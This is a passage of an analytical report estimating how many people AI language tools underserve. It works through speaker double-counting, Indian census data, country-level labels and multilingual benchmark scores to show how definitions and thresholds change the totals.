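The article's figure may come from the July 2020 version of the Joshi et al. table, which gives 1.24 billion speakers for the three classes with the least data. If so, the article's total is about a billion too low because of an error that Joshi and colleagues had corrected five years earlier.

### What the September 2026 commitment promises

The signatories' goal is that by September 2031 the 3.4 billion people "will be able to use AI tools in their own language and voice". Including voice makes this harder than a goal for text alone, because speech data has to capture accents and dialects as well as words.

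The signatories plan to build a shared stock of openly licensed language data, create benchmarks and scorecards to track progress, turn the data into models and applications that any developer can use, and protect people's privacy and consent. Each organisation will contribute according to its expertise. The commitment sets no sums of money, quotas or penalties, and the signatories will work out its governance over the coming year. According to Pollard, a secretariat will track what each signatory has promised, and the Gates Foundation may nudge partners to fill the larger gaps.

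Nobody has yet defined success precisely enough to measure it. To check the goal in 2031, an outside researcher would need a list of the languages, the number of speakers of each, a test and a pass mark. The planned scorecards could supply all four. They would be most useful if the signatories set all four near the start, because otherwise the signatories could choose an easier test once they knew which languages had improved. The number of people who primarily speak African languages will also grow, from one billion to about 1.1 billion by 2031, because Africa's population is growing by more than 2% a year.

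The choice of test could decide whether the commitment succeeds. If a language counts as soon as a tool accepts it, much of the work may already be done. The Center for Global Development notes that Meta says its speech recognition covers 1,600 languages, but argues that such coverage has not made tools reliable in local communities. The Center wants to count people who get a useful service, such as medical or farming advice. For example, a mother in Rwanda may be most comfortable in Kinyarwanda but use French words when she talks about health. A useful health assistant would have to understand this mix and know which treatments are available near her. A model could pass a standard Kinyarwanda test without doing either.

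Most of the leading Western developers signed: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and the chipmaker NVIDIA, which also builds models. OpenAI's signatory is the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company, so it is less clear what the company itself has promised. Meta and xAI did not sign, nor did any Chinese developer. Developers in poorer countries can adapt openly available models from Meta, DeepSeek or Alibaba without permission, so improving those models would also help many of the people the commitment is meant to reach. The other signatories include the World Bank Group, Unicef, an archbishop, Senegal's digital ministry, and many African and Indian language projects.

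Six days earlier, Google published its own statement, *AI for everyone in every language*, in which senior vice president James Manyika (2026) wrote that the company was moving beyond translating text to building models that understand languages as people use them. He gave Pollard the example of Project Vaani, which Google funds and which aims to record more than 150,000 hours of speech across every district of India. That is a large collection, but it would average only about 190 hours for each of India's nearly 800 districts.

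Elizabeth Kelly, who leads Anthropic's work on beneficial uses of AI, was unusually direct in telling Pollard that the company's products "lag in many African languages in particular". This is fairly strong evidence that the gap is real, because a company has little reason to exaggerate the weaknesses of a model it sells, but it doesn't show how many people the gap affects.

The funding announced so far is modest for a group of this size. *Gates Foundation warns AI could widen inequality as foundation pledges $1B* (Pollard, 2026) reports that the foundation will spend $1 billion on AI over two years. If all of it went to the 3.4 billion people, that would be about 30 cents each, but the sum also covers health, education and farming. The Masakhane grant is about $5 million over 40 months for tools meant to help a billion people, or half a cent per person. A small budget can still achieve a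 lot, since one dataset can improve many models and serve any number of users.

Counting speakers can also make a programme's reach look larger than it is. LINGUA Africa, an existing programme whose backers include Microsoft, Google's philanthropic arm and the Gates Foundation, has 26 projects. Microsoft says they cover more than 50 languages, dialects and sign languages with over 500 million speakers in 47 countries. If the September signatories measure progress by counting speakers, they could report reaching billions of people before most of those people noticed any difference.

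### Interests and reasons behind the definitions

Several organisations that publish these totals also raise money to address the problem or sell products that address it. CLEAR Global asks governments and donors to pay for language data and works on language data projects itself. Google, Microsoft and Amazon, which signed up to the 3.4 billion figure, could gain many new customers if their products worked in more languages. The Gates Foundation gives money away, but a large total helps it persuade others to contribute.

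An organisation's interest in a large number is a good reason to ask for its calculations, especially when donors may use the totals to decide where their money goes. But that interest does not make the number wrong. UNDP runs its own programme of local language projects, yet the article it co-wrote has the lowest total.

The organisations also have serious reasons for their definitions. CLEAR Global works in emergencies, when people urgently need information and there is no time to build a dataset, so it makes sense for it to count everyone who doesn't speak a major language, including people who have no immediate use for a chatbot. But it goes too far in claiming that these 3.7 billion people have the world's lowest incomes. The count may include speakers of smaller European languages such as Danish or Slovene, and it leaves out hundreds of millions of poor people who speak Hindi.

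Stanford HAI's focus on English reflects a concern about jobs as well as data. Koyejo expects workers fluent in English to benefit more as AI changes workplaces. This would be a reason to count a Vietnamese accountant as disadvantaged even if models handled Vietnamese fairly well.

The Gates Foundation's *Goalkeepers 2026 Report* (2026) argues that the market, left alone, will produce AI designed by and for the richest people. The Center for Global Development adds that poor communities may never bring in much revenue, and that a company that pays for language data and shares it also helps its competitors. Both arguments support counting people whom companies have little commercial reason to serve, a narrower group than everyone whose language has little data. Bengali and Marathi, for example, have enough speakers to be attractive markets.

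Song and colleagues are mainly concerned with safety. They point out that nobody can properly test a model's safeguards in a language the model handles poorly. They want developers to define measurable thresholds for language support, and they suggest testing in stages, from recognising a script to following instructions and reasoning in context. A count of people could use any of these stages as its threshold.

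## How do speaker totals become counts of separate people?

Speaker totals include a person once for every language they speak. Imminent's *Economy + Geopolitics*, a page from a translation company's research site, lists how many people in India's 2011 census gave each of 13 languages as their first, second or third. The 13 totals add up to about 1.5 billion, but India had 1.21 billion people. Adding up the speakers of poorly served languages overcounts people in the same way.

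To count separate people, a researcher can start from first languages, because censuses usually record only one per person, and then subtract everyone who has an alternative:

people without a served language = first-language speakers of unserved languages − those of them who are proficient in a served language

A language is served if models meet the chosen service threshold in it. Second-language speakers enter this formula only in the subtraction. If models serve neither Igbo nor Yoruba well, someone who grew up with Igbo and later learned Yoruba is already counted under Igbo, so adding Yoruba's second-language speakers would count her twice.

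### Nigerian Pidgin and the DONDO estimate

Speakers of Nigerian Pidgin are hard to count because far more people learn it later than grow up with it. In *DONDO*, Azunre, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) describe free speech-recognition models that Khaya AI released in July 2026 for 27 language varieties in six African countries. They estimate that the models could reach about 115 million people counting only first-language speakers, or about 290 million including people who learned the languages later.

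| Language | First-language speakers (millions) | With second-language speakers (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| Nigerian Pidgin | 5 | 120 |
| Hausa | 54 | 88 |
| Akan (Twi and Fante) | 11 | 22 |
| Krio | 0.5 | 6 |
| All others | 44 | 57 |
| Total | about 115 | about 290 |

Pidgin alone accounts for nearly two thirds of the difference. Most of its second-language speakers grew up with another Nigerian language, and some are already in the table. A Hausa speaker who also speaks Pidgin counts twice in the larger total. Azunre and colleagues took some care to avoid double counting. They merged Twi and Fante into one Akan population and left out their English and French models, which would have added hundreds of millions of speakers. But they did not remove the overlap between the remaining languages, so the number of separate people must be lower than the total of 290 million speakers.

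Azunre and colleagues reasonably describe both figures as potential reach, so they had no reason to subtract people who can already use a speech tool in English. Neither figure is therefore a count of underserved people. If models serve Pidgin badly, that adds at most 5 million people to the underserved total, because its other speakers are counted under another first language. A good Pidgin model could help far more people than the first-language figure suggests, because up to 120 million would gain a language that models serve well, though many already had English.

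Estimates of second-language use are also less certain. Occhini and colleagues put the number of Pidgin speakers at about 85 million, 35 million fewer than the DONDO table. Some databases also mix first-language counts with totals that include second-language speakers in one column. EleutherAI takes its speaker numbers from Glottolog, a catalogue of languages that mostly reports first-language speakers. Where Glottolog has no entry, EleutherAI uses the highest number in Wikidata, which often includes second-language speakers. For a language like Pidgin, switching between the two kinds of figure could change the number by a factor of 24.

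### Moroccan Arabic, Bhojpuri and mixed speech

To use the formula, a researcher must also decide where one language ends and another begins. Most children in Morocco grow up speaking Moroccan Arabic and learn Standard Arabic, the language of news and official documents, largely at school. Suppose, for illustration, that 30 million people speak Moroccan Arabic at home and 20 million of them read Standard Arabic or French well. A researcher who counts them all as speakers of the macrolanguage Arabic, and treats Arabic as served, counts none of them as underserved. If the researcher instead treats Moroccan Arabic as a separate, unserved language, the count is 30 million, or 10 million after subtracting those who read Standard Arabic or French well. For a voice assistant, even 10 million may be too low, because many people who read Standard Arabic comfortably would find it odd to speak it.

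A researcher who added up every point on EleutherAI's chart would count Moroccans twice, once under Arabic and once under their own variety.

Bhojpuri, spoken in northern India and Nepal, raises the same problem, but with better data. Enumerators for India's census ask for each person's mother tongue, meaning the language their mother spoke to them in childhood, and must write down whatever name the person gives. In 2011 they recorded 19,569 different answers. *Language* (Office of the Registrar General, India, 2018) explains how the census office reduced these to 1,369 mother tongues and then grouped the larger ones into 121 languages. It reports 528.3 million Hindi speakers, but only 322.2 million of them said "Hindi". The other 206 million included 50.6 million who said Bhojpuri, 25.8 million who said Rajasthani and 16.2 million who said Chhattisgarhi.

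In some places, the grouping greatly changes how many speakers a language appears to have. The India Forum's *India's Linguistic Diversity* (2022) reports that 86% of people in the state of Himachal Pradesh are Hindi speakers under the official grouping, but only 16% named Hindi as their mother tongue. For India as a whole, the chance that two randomly chosen people have different first languages is 78% when mother tongues are grouped into the official languages and 90% when they are counted separately.

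The linguist Ganesh Devy told DW that Bhojpuri is a different language from Hindi and that the census should not have absorbed it. A count of underserved people depends more on whether Bhojpuri speakers can use a model in Hindi. Many surely can, because schools and government offices in the region use Hindi, but the census cannot show how many. The News Minute reports that more than 90% of people in Bihar and Uttar Pradesh, two states with many Bhojpuri speakers, speak only one language. That figure probably includes people who speak Bhojpuri at home and learned Hindi at school, because the official grouping treats the two as the same language.

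Merging languages can also make a count more accurate. The India Forum notes that if mutual understanding defined a language, Hindi, Urdu and Punjabi would be one language, while Rajasthani and Kumauni would be separate ones. An Urdu speaker can follow much spoken Hindi but may not read its script, so she might be served by a Hindi voice assistant but underserved by a Hindi chatbot. Some datasets label Malay and Indonesian as unrelated, which inflates a headcount because speakers of one can often understand the other.

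Many people also mix languages within a sentence, which census forms don't record. Khaya AI trained its DONDO models mainly on recordings of people reading religious texts aloud, and Azunre and colleagues warn that the models may do worse on mixed speech. The multilingual versions also require users to pick a language before speaking. A woman in Nairobi who moves between Kikuyu, Swahili and English has no correct choice, even though a count by language would class her as served through at least one of them.

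### A worked count for India

India has unusually good data for the formula because its census asks which other languages people know. Suppose only Hindi and English, the national government's two official languages, are served. In 2011, under the official grouping, 528.3 million people had Hindi as their first language and 0.3 million had English. That leaves 682 million people whose first language is unserved.

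The next step is to subtract those who know Hindi or English. Hindi was the second language of 139.2 million people and English of 83.1 million. The English figure includes some native Hindi speakers, who are not among the 682 million and so must come out. According to the magazine Swarajya, there were about 32 million of them. Each person has only one second language, so nobody appears in both groups:

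139.2 + 83.1 − 32 = 190 million

682 − 190 = 492 million

A looser definition would also count third languages. Hindi was the third language of 24.2 million people, and English was the third language of about 43 million people who were not native Hindi speakers. Many of these people are already in the 190 million, such as a Tamil speaker with English second and Hindi third. If none were, the number of people with an alternative would rise to 257 million and the number without one would fall to 425 million. The number without one is probably much closer to 492 million, because people who know Hindi or English as a third language usually know the other as their second.

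A stricter definition would require fluency. VoxEU's *English skills raise wages for some, not all, in India* describes a 2005 survey in which 4% of Indian adults said they could converse fluently in English and another 16% said they could converse a little, so one in five of those with some English was fluent. If the same were true of everyone who knows Hindi or English as a second language, only 38 million people would have an alternative. This estimate is probably too strict for Hindi, which many Indians hear constantly in films and on television and which is related to several of the other large languages.

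| Who counts as having an alternative (India, 2011) | People with an alternative | People without a served language |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone with Hindi or English as second or third language | 190 to 257 million | 425 to 492 million |
| Anyone with Hindi or English as second language | 190 million | 492 million |
| Fluent speakers only (assumed to be one in five) | 38 million | 644 million |
| Nobody | 0 | 682 million |

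All four rows treat Bhojpuri and the other mother tongues in the Hindi group as served. If models serve these languages badly, and their speakers could not manage in standard Hindi or English, each row would rise by up to 206 million. That is more than the difference between accepting any second language and accepting none. If English were the only served language, the total would be far higher on any definition. It would be 1.08 billion people if everyone who listed English had an alternative, and 1.16 billion if only the fluent 4% did.

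Self-reported language ability is an unreliable basis for these counts. About 20% of adults claimed some English in the 2005 survey, but only 10.7% of people did so in the 2011 census. *Indianisation of English as a Language* (Vishal, 2025) cites a 2019 survey in which about 6% claimed any English, and another figure implying that 28% of men and 17% of women have some. Knowledge of English is very unlikely to have fallen so far in 14 years while more children were going to school, so the surveys must have used different questions or reached different people.

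Young children cause a smaller distortion. The notes to *Population by Bilingualism, Trilingualism, Age and Sex, Census 2001* state that the census office treated all children aged five or under as knowing no second language. If it did the same in 2011, the 492 million include tens of millions of small children. Many of them will learn Hindi or English at school, and few need a chatbot yet.

The data are also 15 years old. India's population has grown by about a fifth since 2011, so the 492 million would be almost 600 million today if the proportions had stayed the same, but they have probably changed. The Hindi-speaking north has grown faster than the south, and People's Archive of Rural India's *Language Atlas of India, 2011* notes that the share of Indians who know a second language, just over 26%, was already the highest on record. Both trends would lower that estimate.

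India's next census will provide better figures. It will run from January 25 to February 28, 2027 in most of the country, according to Business Standard's *Population Census to be held from Jan 25 to Feb 28, 2027* (2026). The Pioneer's *Census 2027 to collect mobile, Aadhaar, bank accounts, ID details alongside caste* (2026) reports that it will cover mother tongue, other languages known, literacy and digital literacy. If the census office publishes the answers in combination, a researcher could count the people who can read and know how to use a device but don't know any served language.

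People do not always name the language they use, though, and the choice can be political. Hindustan Times' *Census 2027* (2026) describes a Central Sanskrit University campaign that aims to reach 100 million people before the count, with a slogan meaning "my language is Sanskrit". Only 24,821 people named Sanskrit as their mother tongue in 2011. If 1% of the campaign's target audience did so in 2027, the number would rise to about a million, even with no new speakers. In 2011, enumerators who suspected an organised movement had to record the answer anyway and report it to their supervisors.

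### Labelling whole countries

Few countries have language data as detailed as India's, so some researchers label an entire country by its main language. *AI Diffusion in Low Resource Language Countries* (Misra, Zamir and colleagues, 2025), from Microsoft's AI for Good lab, uses this method to test whether people use AI less in countries whose main language has little data, after accounting for differences in wealth and infrastructure.

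They sorted languages into high-, mid- and low-resource groups by amount of web text and model performance. They then had GPT-5 read each country's entry in the CIA World Factbook and identify the dominant language. Each country received that language's label, or the low-resource label if the language was on neither of the other lists. They measured use with Microsoft's own estimates of the share of working-age people who use AI in 147 economies.

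In 2025 that share was 9.9% in low-resource-language countries and 21.3% elsewhere. Most of this difference has little to do with language, because the low-resource countries are poorer and have less electricity and internet access. Misra and colleagues therefore adjusted for income per person, electricity, internet access and age structure. They gave more weight to comparison countries that resembled the low-resource ones, then estimated how much higher AI use would be in the low-resource countries if their languages had more data.

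The adjusted gap was 2.1 percentage points, which is about 20% of the low-resource countries' level of use but less than a fifth of the unadjusted gap. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.4 to 3.8 points, or 4% to 38% of those countries' level of use, so the effect could be trivial or large. Three other statistical methods gave estimates between 1.7 and 2.3 points, and for two of them the interval just includes zero. The estimate for 2024 was smaller, at 1.2 points, but a separate test showed no clear sign that the gap had widened.

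The interval is wide partly because few of the comparison countries are much like the low-resource ones. Misra and colleagues report an effective sample size for the comparison group of 21.1, from the standard formula:

effective sample size = (sum of weights)² / (sum of squared weights)

Four equally weighted countries count as four, but if one has a weight of 10 and the others have weights of 1, they count as only about 1.6 because that one country dominates the average. The comparison group in this study carries about as much information as 21 equally weighted countries.

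The abstract calls language "a significant, independent barrier", which is stronger than the evidence allows. The adjustment leaves out schooling and literacy, although the introduction mentions education as a reason some countries adopt AI sooner. Countries where few people finish school may well have both less web text and fewer AI users. The result is still useful as the first attempt to measure the effect across countries, and it suggests that language more likely than not has some effect.

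The country labels are a bigger problem for a headcount. Nigeria, Kenya and the Democratic Republic of Congo are labeled high-resource, apparently because the program chose English or French as their dominant language. Haiti is also labeled high-resource, but nearly everyone there speaks Haitian Creole. So is Paraguay, though the paper gives Guarani, one of Paraguay's two official languages, as an example of a low-resource language. Indonesia is labeled low-resource even though the paper lists Indonesian as mid-resource. Kenya and Tanzania share Swahili as a national language, but their labels are at opposite ends of the scale.

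The countries labeled low-resource have about 1.5 billion people in total, based on round population figures for 2025. Moving Nigeria (240 million), DR Congo (110 million) and Kenya (60 million) into that group would add about 410 million, and moving Indonesia out would remove about 285 million. The total would rise only to about 1.7 billion, but nearly 700 million people would have changed groups. Two researchers could publish similar totals while disagreeing about whether most of central and western Africa is underserved.

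Country labels also hide differences within countries. India is mid-resource in the study because of Hindi, so all of its people fall outside the low-resource group, including the 492 million who spoke neither Hindi nor English as a first or second language in 2011.

These labels may also have affected the 2.1-point estimate. The weighting favours comparison countries that are poor, young and short of electricity, and many such countries labelled high-resource are in Africa, including DR Congo, Chad and Mali. If most people there don't speak French well, the comparison is partly between low-resource countries, which would make the estimated gap too small. This may be why Misra and colleagues found similar or larger effects when they classified countries in other ways. They acknowledge that multilingual countries are hard to label and that data on second-language speakers are often missing.

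This measure gives a much smaller number than a count of speakers. If about 60% of the 1.5 billion are of working age, 2.1 points is roughly 20 million additional AI users, with a range of about 3 to 35 million. That is how many people might start using AI if the language gap closed and nothing else changed. It excludes everyone who already uses a model and gets poor answers.

### People who cannot read, hear or get online

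Knowing a served language helps only if the person can use it in the form a tool requires. A market trader in Uttar Pradesh who speaks fluent Hindi but cannot read it could use a good voice assistant but not a written chatbot. Misra and colleagues raise the same concern about countries with high-resource official languages and low literacy. A careful count would therefore use two lists of served languages, one for text and one for speech, and match each person to the list that applies to them.

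Voice tools exclude deaf people who sign, and the written language around them is often a second language, because sign languages have their own grammar and are not versions of the local spoken language. Language statistics can also hide them. Enumerators for India's 2011 census were instructed to record the mother's spoken language for anyone who was deaf and did not speak. A deaf woman in Chennai who uses Indian Sign Language and does not speak would be counted as a Tamil speaker if her mother spoke Tamil, and no later correction to the Tamil total could show that she signs.

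Adjusting a speaker total for internet access requires knowing which speakers are online. In a hypothetical low-income country, 100 million people have an unserved first language, 30 million of them know French well, and 32 million use the internet, in line with ITU's average for such countries. If French speakers were no more likely than anyone else to be online, about 22 million people would be online without a served language. But people who stayed in school are more likely both to know French well and to own a smartphone. If 25 million of the internet users know French, only 7 million are left. Multiplying the number of people without a served language by the country's rate of internet use could therefore overstate the number underserved today by a factor of three.

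For planning, the full 70 million people without French is the better number, because datasets take years to build.

### Is a bilingual person underserved?

Organisations that publish headcounts disagree about whether to include people who also speak a major language, usually without discussing it. CLEAR Global's total leaves them out. The Gates Foundation's commitment aims for AI in people's own languages, so it still covers a Wolof speaker with perfect French. In the Indian example, this choice changes the count by 190 million people.

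The main argument for leaving bilingual people out of the count is that it helps funders set priorities. A software engineer in Bengaluru whose first language is Kannada may have studied in English, may work in it and may prefer it for technical questions. Models already serve her about as well as they serve anyone. Counting her with a farmer who speaks only Kannada makes the total less useful to a funder who wants to help people who have no other language to use.

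However, having to switch languages has drawbacks. People who get by in a second language at work may not have the words for a symptom or a family dispute. Answers in that language may also apply to the wrong country. In *Location Not Found*, Mor-Lan, Goldman and colleagues (2026) asked 32 models questions whose answers vary by country, such as the emergency phone number, without naming a country. When they asked in French, the answers favoured France and under-represented Haiti, Congo and Mali. A Congolese user who switches from Lingala to French may therefore get a fluent answer about another country. So may a Congolese user whose first language is French, and a count based on language would miss both. The India Forum also argues, on grounds of rights, that speakers of Bhojpuri or Marwari should not have to use Hindi in schools and public offices to receive what others receive in their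 own language.

The argument from rights supports counting everyone whose first language is unserved, whatever else they speak. For most other purposes, it seems better to ask whether a person can do a particular task in their second language. The engineer can write a work email in English, so she is served for that task. The 16% of adults who told the 2005 survey that they speak a little English probably could not describe chest pain accurately to a health assistant. By that standard, the Indian total for demanding tasks is above 492 million, and perhaps not far below the 644 million in the fluency row.

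Counting by household would be another mistake. VoxEU reports that 26% of Indian men speak at least a little English but only 14% of women do, so a husband who can use the family's phone in English may have a wife who cannot.

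## How well do current models work in languages with little data?

Researchers who estimate the number of underserved people from web text assume that models work badly wherever text is scarce, but that assumption has become less reliable. On one widely reported exam, the strongest models now do nearly as well in Yoruba as in English. Other recent models still do much worse in African languages than in English on short everyday requests written by speakers of those languages. A headcount based on performance therefore depends heavily on which test and model the researcher picks.

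### Combining test scores with speaker numbers

Blasi, Anastasopoulos and Neubig (2021), in *Systematic Inequalities in Language Technology Performance across the World's Languages*, proposed a way to turn test scores in many languages into one number. They first work out each language's utility, which is its score as a share of the best possible score:

u(L) = score in language L / best possible score

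If nobody knows the best possible score, they use the highest score in any language instead. They then give each language a weight based on its number of speakers, n:

d(L) = n(L)^τ / sum of n^τ over all languages

The exponent τ (tau) lies between 0 and 1. At 1, a language's weight is its share of speakers, so every speaker counts equally. At 0, every language counts equally, whether it has a billion speakers or a hundred. The global metric is the weighted average of the utilities:

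M = sum over all languages of d(L) × u(L)

M would be 0 if nobody benefited and 1 if every language had perfect technology.

The choice of τ matters a lot, as three languages from the translation test by Burkert and colleagues show. French, with 310 million speakers, averaged 0.87. Paraguayan Guarani, with 6 million, averaged 0.31, and Fijian, with 350,000, averaged 0.29. These scores are also the utilities because the best possible score is 1.

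| | τ = 1 | τ = 0.3 | τ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight of French | 98% | 70% | 33% |
| Weight of Guarani | 1.9% | 21% | 33% |
| Weight of Fijian | 0.1% | 9% | 33% |
| Global metric M | 0.86 | 0.70 | 0.49 |
| Rise in M if French became perfect | 0.127 | 0.090 | 0.043 |
| Rise in M if Guarani became perfect | 0.013 | 0.147 | 0.230 |
| Rise in M if Fijian became perfect | 0.001 | 0.065 | 0.237 |

The same three scores indicate good service if every person counts equally, but poor service if every language does. As the weighting shifts from people to languages, the most valuable improvement changes from French to Guarani to Fijian. Blasi and colleagues found the same pattern in 2021 systems. When they weighted by people, Mandarin, Hindi and Spanish took priority, although these were already fairly well served. Languages such as Amharic, Bengali and Yoruba took priority when they balanced the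 two weightings, and very small languages such as Warlpiri, in Australia, did when they weighted by language.

*Evaluating the Diversity, Equity and Inclusion of NLP Technology* (2022) applies the formula to Indian languages and sets τ at 1 to measure the benefit to people. Both that paper and *GlobalBench* (2023) separately measure how evenly quality is spread across languages, since an average can rise while some languages get no benefit.

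Even with τ at 1, the metric measures the total shortfall in service, not the number of people underserved. In the example, M is 0.14 below a perfect score, which is equivalent to about 45 million of the 316 million speakers getting no service at all. French speakers account for about 40 million of that, because there are so many of them and each loses a little. A threshold is cruder but better at finding the people whom a model fails. If "served" means a score of at least 0.6, about 6 million people are underserved, all of them speakers of Guarani or Fijian.

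The formula also assumes that half the score means half the benefit. But a translated medicine leaflet that names the drug and omits the dose is less than half as useful as a correct one. Blasi and colleagues acknowledge that the relation between scores and real benefit may be more complicated. They also acknowledge assuming that everyone counted as a speaker is comfortable with the standard version of the language.

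### Scores on translated exams

The most convenient figures for comparing languages come from MMMLU, a multiple-choice exam on academic and professional subjects that professional translators translated from English into 14 other languages. Anthropic's *Multilingual support*, a page for developers, gives each Claude model's score in these languages as a percentage of its English score. The table below shows six of the languages. The percentages in the 2024 column are calculated from the raw scores that Anthropic published at the time.

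| Language | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024) | Claude Opus 4.1 (August 2025) | Strongest model in the current table | Weakest model in the current table |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Korean | 92.8% | 96.6% | 99.6% | 97.0% |
| Japanese | 92.7% | 96.9% | 99.5% | 97.4% |
| Hindi | 89.3% | 96.8% | 99.4% | 96.6% |
| Bengali | 85.9% | 95.7% | 99.2% | 95.4% |
| Swahili | 83.9% | 89.8% | 99.2% | 94.0% |
| Yoruba | 64.9% | 80.3% | 98.5% | 87.0% |

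The Yoruba score rose from about two thirds of the English score to almost all of it in roughly two years. Part of this rise comes from extra computation rather than better Yoruba. Anthropic ran the current models at their highest effort setting, which lets them reason at length before answering. The 2024 model had no such setting. The exam has also become easy for the strongest models. Once a model gets nearly everything right in English, its scores in other languages can catch up even if harder questions would still show a gap.

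The weakest current model still scores 13% lower in Yoruba than in English, so anyone counting underserved people has to specify the model as well as the language. Burkert and colleagues also found, across models from 13 developers, that those that cost more to run tended to translate better, with a rank correlation of 0.71. A clinic that can only afford a small model may get the quality of service that the best models offered a year or two ago.

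Recent system cards, the reports that developers publish with new models, can be less informative about individual languages. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, from September, gives only an average score, 94.0%, for Global MMLU, a version of the same exam in 42 languages, including Igbo and Chichewa. A model that scored 95% in 40 languages and 74% in the other two would have the same average.

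The card's other average is more useful because it covers fewer languages. On MILU, a test of culturally specific knowledge in English and ten Indian languages, Fable 5.1 averaged 93.0%. Even if it scored 100% in English, Hindi and Bengali, its average across the other eight languages must be at least 90.4%. Those languages (Gujarati, Kannada, Malayalam, Marathi, Odia, Punjabi, Tamil and Telugu) had about 440 million first-language speakers in India in 2011. Most of these people would be counted as underserved if the measure were web text, because each of their languages probably makes up less than 0.1% of pages, but few would be if the measure were this model's MILU scores.

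### How the threshold changes the count

A language could count as served if the model's score is within 5, 10 or 20 points of English, on a scale where English is 100. The next table shows the total number of speakers of MMMLU languages that miss each threshold. The totals are based on the assumption that the eight languages left out of the table above, which all scored higher than Hindi in 2024, are still within 5 points.

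| Model | More than 5 points below English | More than 10 points below | More than 20 points below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (2024) | 3.0 billion | 1.0 billion | 46 million |
| Claude Opus 4.1 (2025) | 135 million | 135 million | 0 |
| Weakest current model | 135 million | 46 million | 0 |
| Strongest current model | 0 | 0 | 0 |

These totals use recent estimates that include second-language speakers, so they count some people more than once. They cover only the 14 languages on the exam.

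For the 2024 model, raising the threshold from 5 points to 10 removes 2 billion speakers from the count, because Chinese, Arabic, Indonesian, German, Japanese and Korean were all between 5 and 10 points behind English. Small differences in scores can also change the count. Claude Opus 4.1 missed the 10-point threshold in Swahili by 0.2 points, which adds about 90 million speakers.

The strict threshold was probably too strict in 2024. Few people would have called German speakers underserved because a model scored 94% as well in German as in English. But the zero in the bottom row is just as hard to believe, because of the exam used to score the models.

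### What translated exams miss

A model can pass a multiple-choice exam without writing a sentence in the language. Burkert and colleagues point out that it can answer such questions from factual knowledge while having a weak grasp of the language's grammar. The questions were also written in English for English-speaking students, and translators turn them into careful standard prose. This is quite different from a farmer's hurried question, with spelling mistakes and a few English words. The original English questions have been public for years, so models may have been trained on many of them, along with the answers.

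Global PIQA, a test of everyday common sense, avoids some of these problems because researchers wrote its questions in more than 100 language varieties instead of translating them. Models still choose an answer rather than write one.

M-GATE, the benchmark by Burkert and colleagues, requires the model to produce text in each language, and its test sentences are private. Three other models judge how much of the meaning survives translation from English into the language and back. Three professional linguists scored a sample of 300 results, and their average scores correlated well (0.78) with the judges' averages. The agreement was just as good for languages with little data, because both the linguists and the judges compared only the original English sentence and the one translated back.

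The gaps are much larger on this test than on the exam, with averages of almost 0.9 for German and about 0.3 for Fijian. These averages include many small and older models, however. The best recent models reach about 0.74 in M-GATE's lowest tier, which is still well below the average for German. The ten languages in that tier have about 140 million speakers in total, more than half of them speakers of Tagalog.

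Round-trip translation is an imperfect test. A mistake on the way out can cancel a mistake on the way back, so a bad translation sometimes gets a good score. A low score may also partly reflect how hard it is to convey an idea in both English and the other language, rather than a weak model. Most of the lost meaning was in things that speakers imply rather than state, so the test is harder than literally translating a form or a news report.

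M-GATE also tests whether models can spot grammatical mistakes. One Fijian sentence about eating a fish uses a verb form that cannot take an object, and three of the five models used to build the test missed the error. On such trick sentences, most models do no better than guessing on average across languages, although most beat guessing in a few, such as Nepali and Kinyarwanda. The same models do well on ordinary mistakes. Because the trick sentences differ between languages, these results don't show whether models are worse at checking Fijian than English, but they do give teachers a reason not to rely on a model to correct homework.

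### Everyday requests in African languages

*One Confidence Threshold, Unequal Coverage* (Yao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) provides some of the best recent evidence on African languages, though it was designed to answer a different question. It tested systems that sort users' requests by type, such as setting an alarm or playing music. The system gives a probability for each possible type. If the highest probability is at least 0.9, the system acts on the request as that type. Otherwise, it passes the request to a person.

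In one example, a user asks what time it is. OpenAI's gpt-6-luna picked the right request type in all three languages, but with a probability of 0.98 in English, 0.52 in Swahili and 0.30 in Javanese. The English speaker gets an immediate answer, and the Swahili and Javanese speakers have to wait for a person.

Yao and colleagues repeated this with 1,000 requests in each of 51 languages on systems from OpenAI, Microsoft and Perplexity. With gpt-6-luna, the software could handle 59% of English requests automatically, 36% of Swahili ones and 27% of Javanese ones. English had the highest share on all three systems. Differences in accuracy explain only part of the gap between languages. Among requests that a system classified correctly in both English and another language, the English version passed the threshold more often, by an average of 8.6 to 11.7 percentage points.

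The share of requests that a system gets right but still passes to a person is:

correct but passed on = accuracy − share handled × (1 − error rate among those handled)

gpt-6-luna got 78% of English requests right but handled only 59% without passing them to a person, with a 5.1% error rate on those it handled. It therefore passed on 22% of English requests that it had got right (78% − 59% × (1 − 0.051)). For Swahili, the figure was 32%. An accuracy test would count all of these as successes, although the user may be left waiting for someone who speaks Swahili. Even with a separate threshold for each language, set to aim for the same 5% error rate, the systems could handle 17 to 19 percentage points more of the English requests than of those in the average other language.

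Those 1,000 requests were translations from English, so the researchers also used requests written by native speakers of 16 African languages. They compared 622 of these with human translations into English. In a separate comparison, they had a small OpenAI model translate 640 requests from each of five larger languages (Swahili, Amharic, Hausa, Yoruba and Zulu).

| System | 16 languages: original | 16 languages: human English translation | Five larger languages: original | Five larger languages: machine English translation |
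|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-6-luna | 67% correct | 86% | 84% | 89% |
| Perplexity Decider | 69% | 89% | 81% | 91% |
| Microsoft-Decision-1 | 53% | 88% | 70% | 92% |

Across the 16 languages, the systems were 19 to 35 points less accurate with the original than with its translation. This is hard to reconcile with the near-perfect Swahili and Yoruba exam scores, but the two tests used different models, the exam scores come from models reasoning at maximum effort, and most of the 16 languages are not on the exam. Short, informal requests may also be harder to understand than carefully translated exam questions.

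For the five larger languages, which have roughly 300 million speakers in total, the number of people counted as underserved depends on the product. Average accuracy in these languages is about 5 points below English on gpt-6-luna, 10 on Perplexity's system and 22 on Microsoft's. A researcher who allows a gap of either 10 or 20 points would count all 300 million speakers as served by the first two systems and none as served by the third. Because each figure is an average over the five languages, the result could differ for individual languages.

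Machine translation into English may also be a cheap way to improve results. It raised accuracy for all three systems in the table, by as much as 22 points for Microsoft's. In the 51-language test, translating every request into English reduced the gap in automatic handling to about one point at the 0.9 threshold. But this approach depends on the translator, so it would be much less safe for Fijian, or for a medical message in which one mistranslated phrase changes the meaning.

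### Open-ended questions and speech

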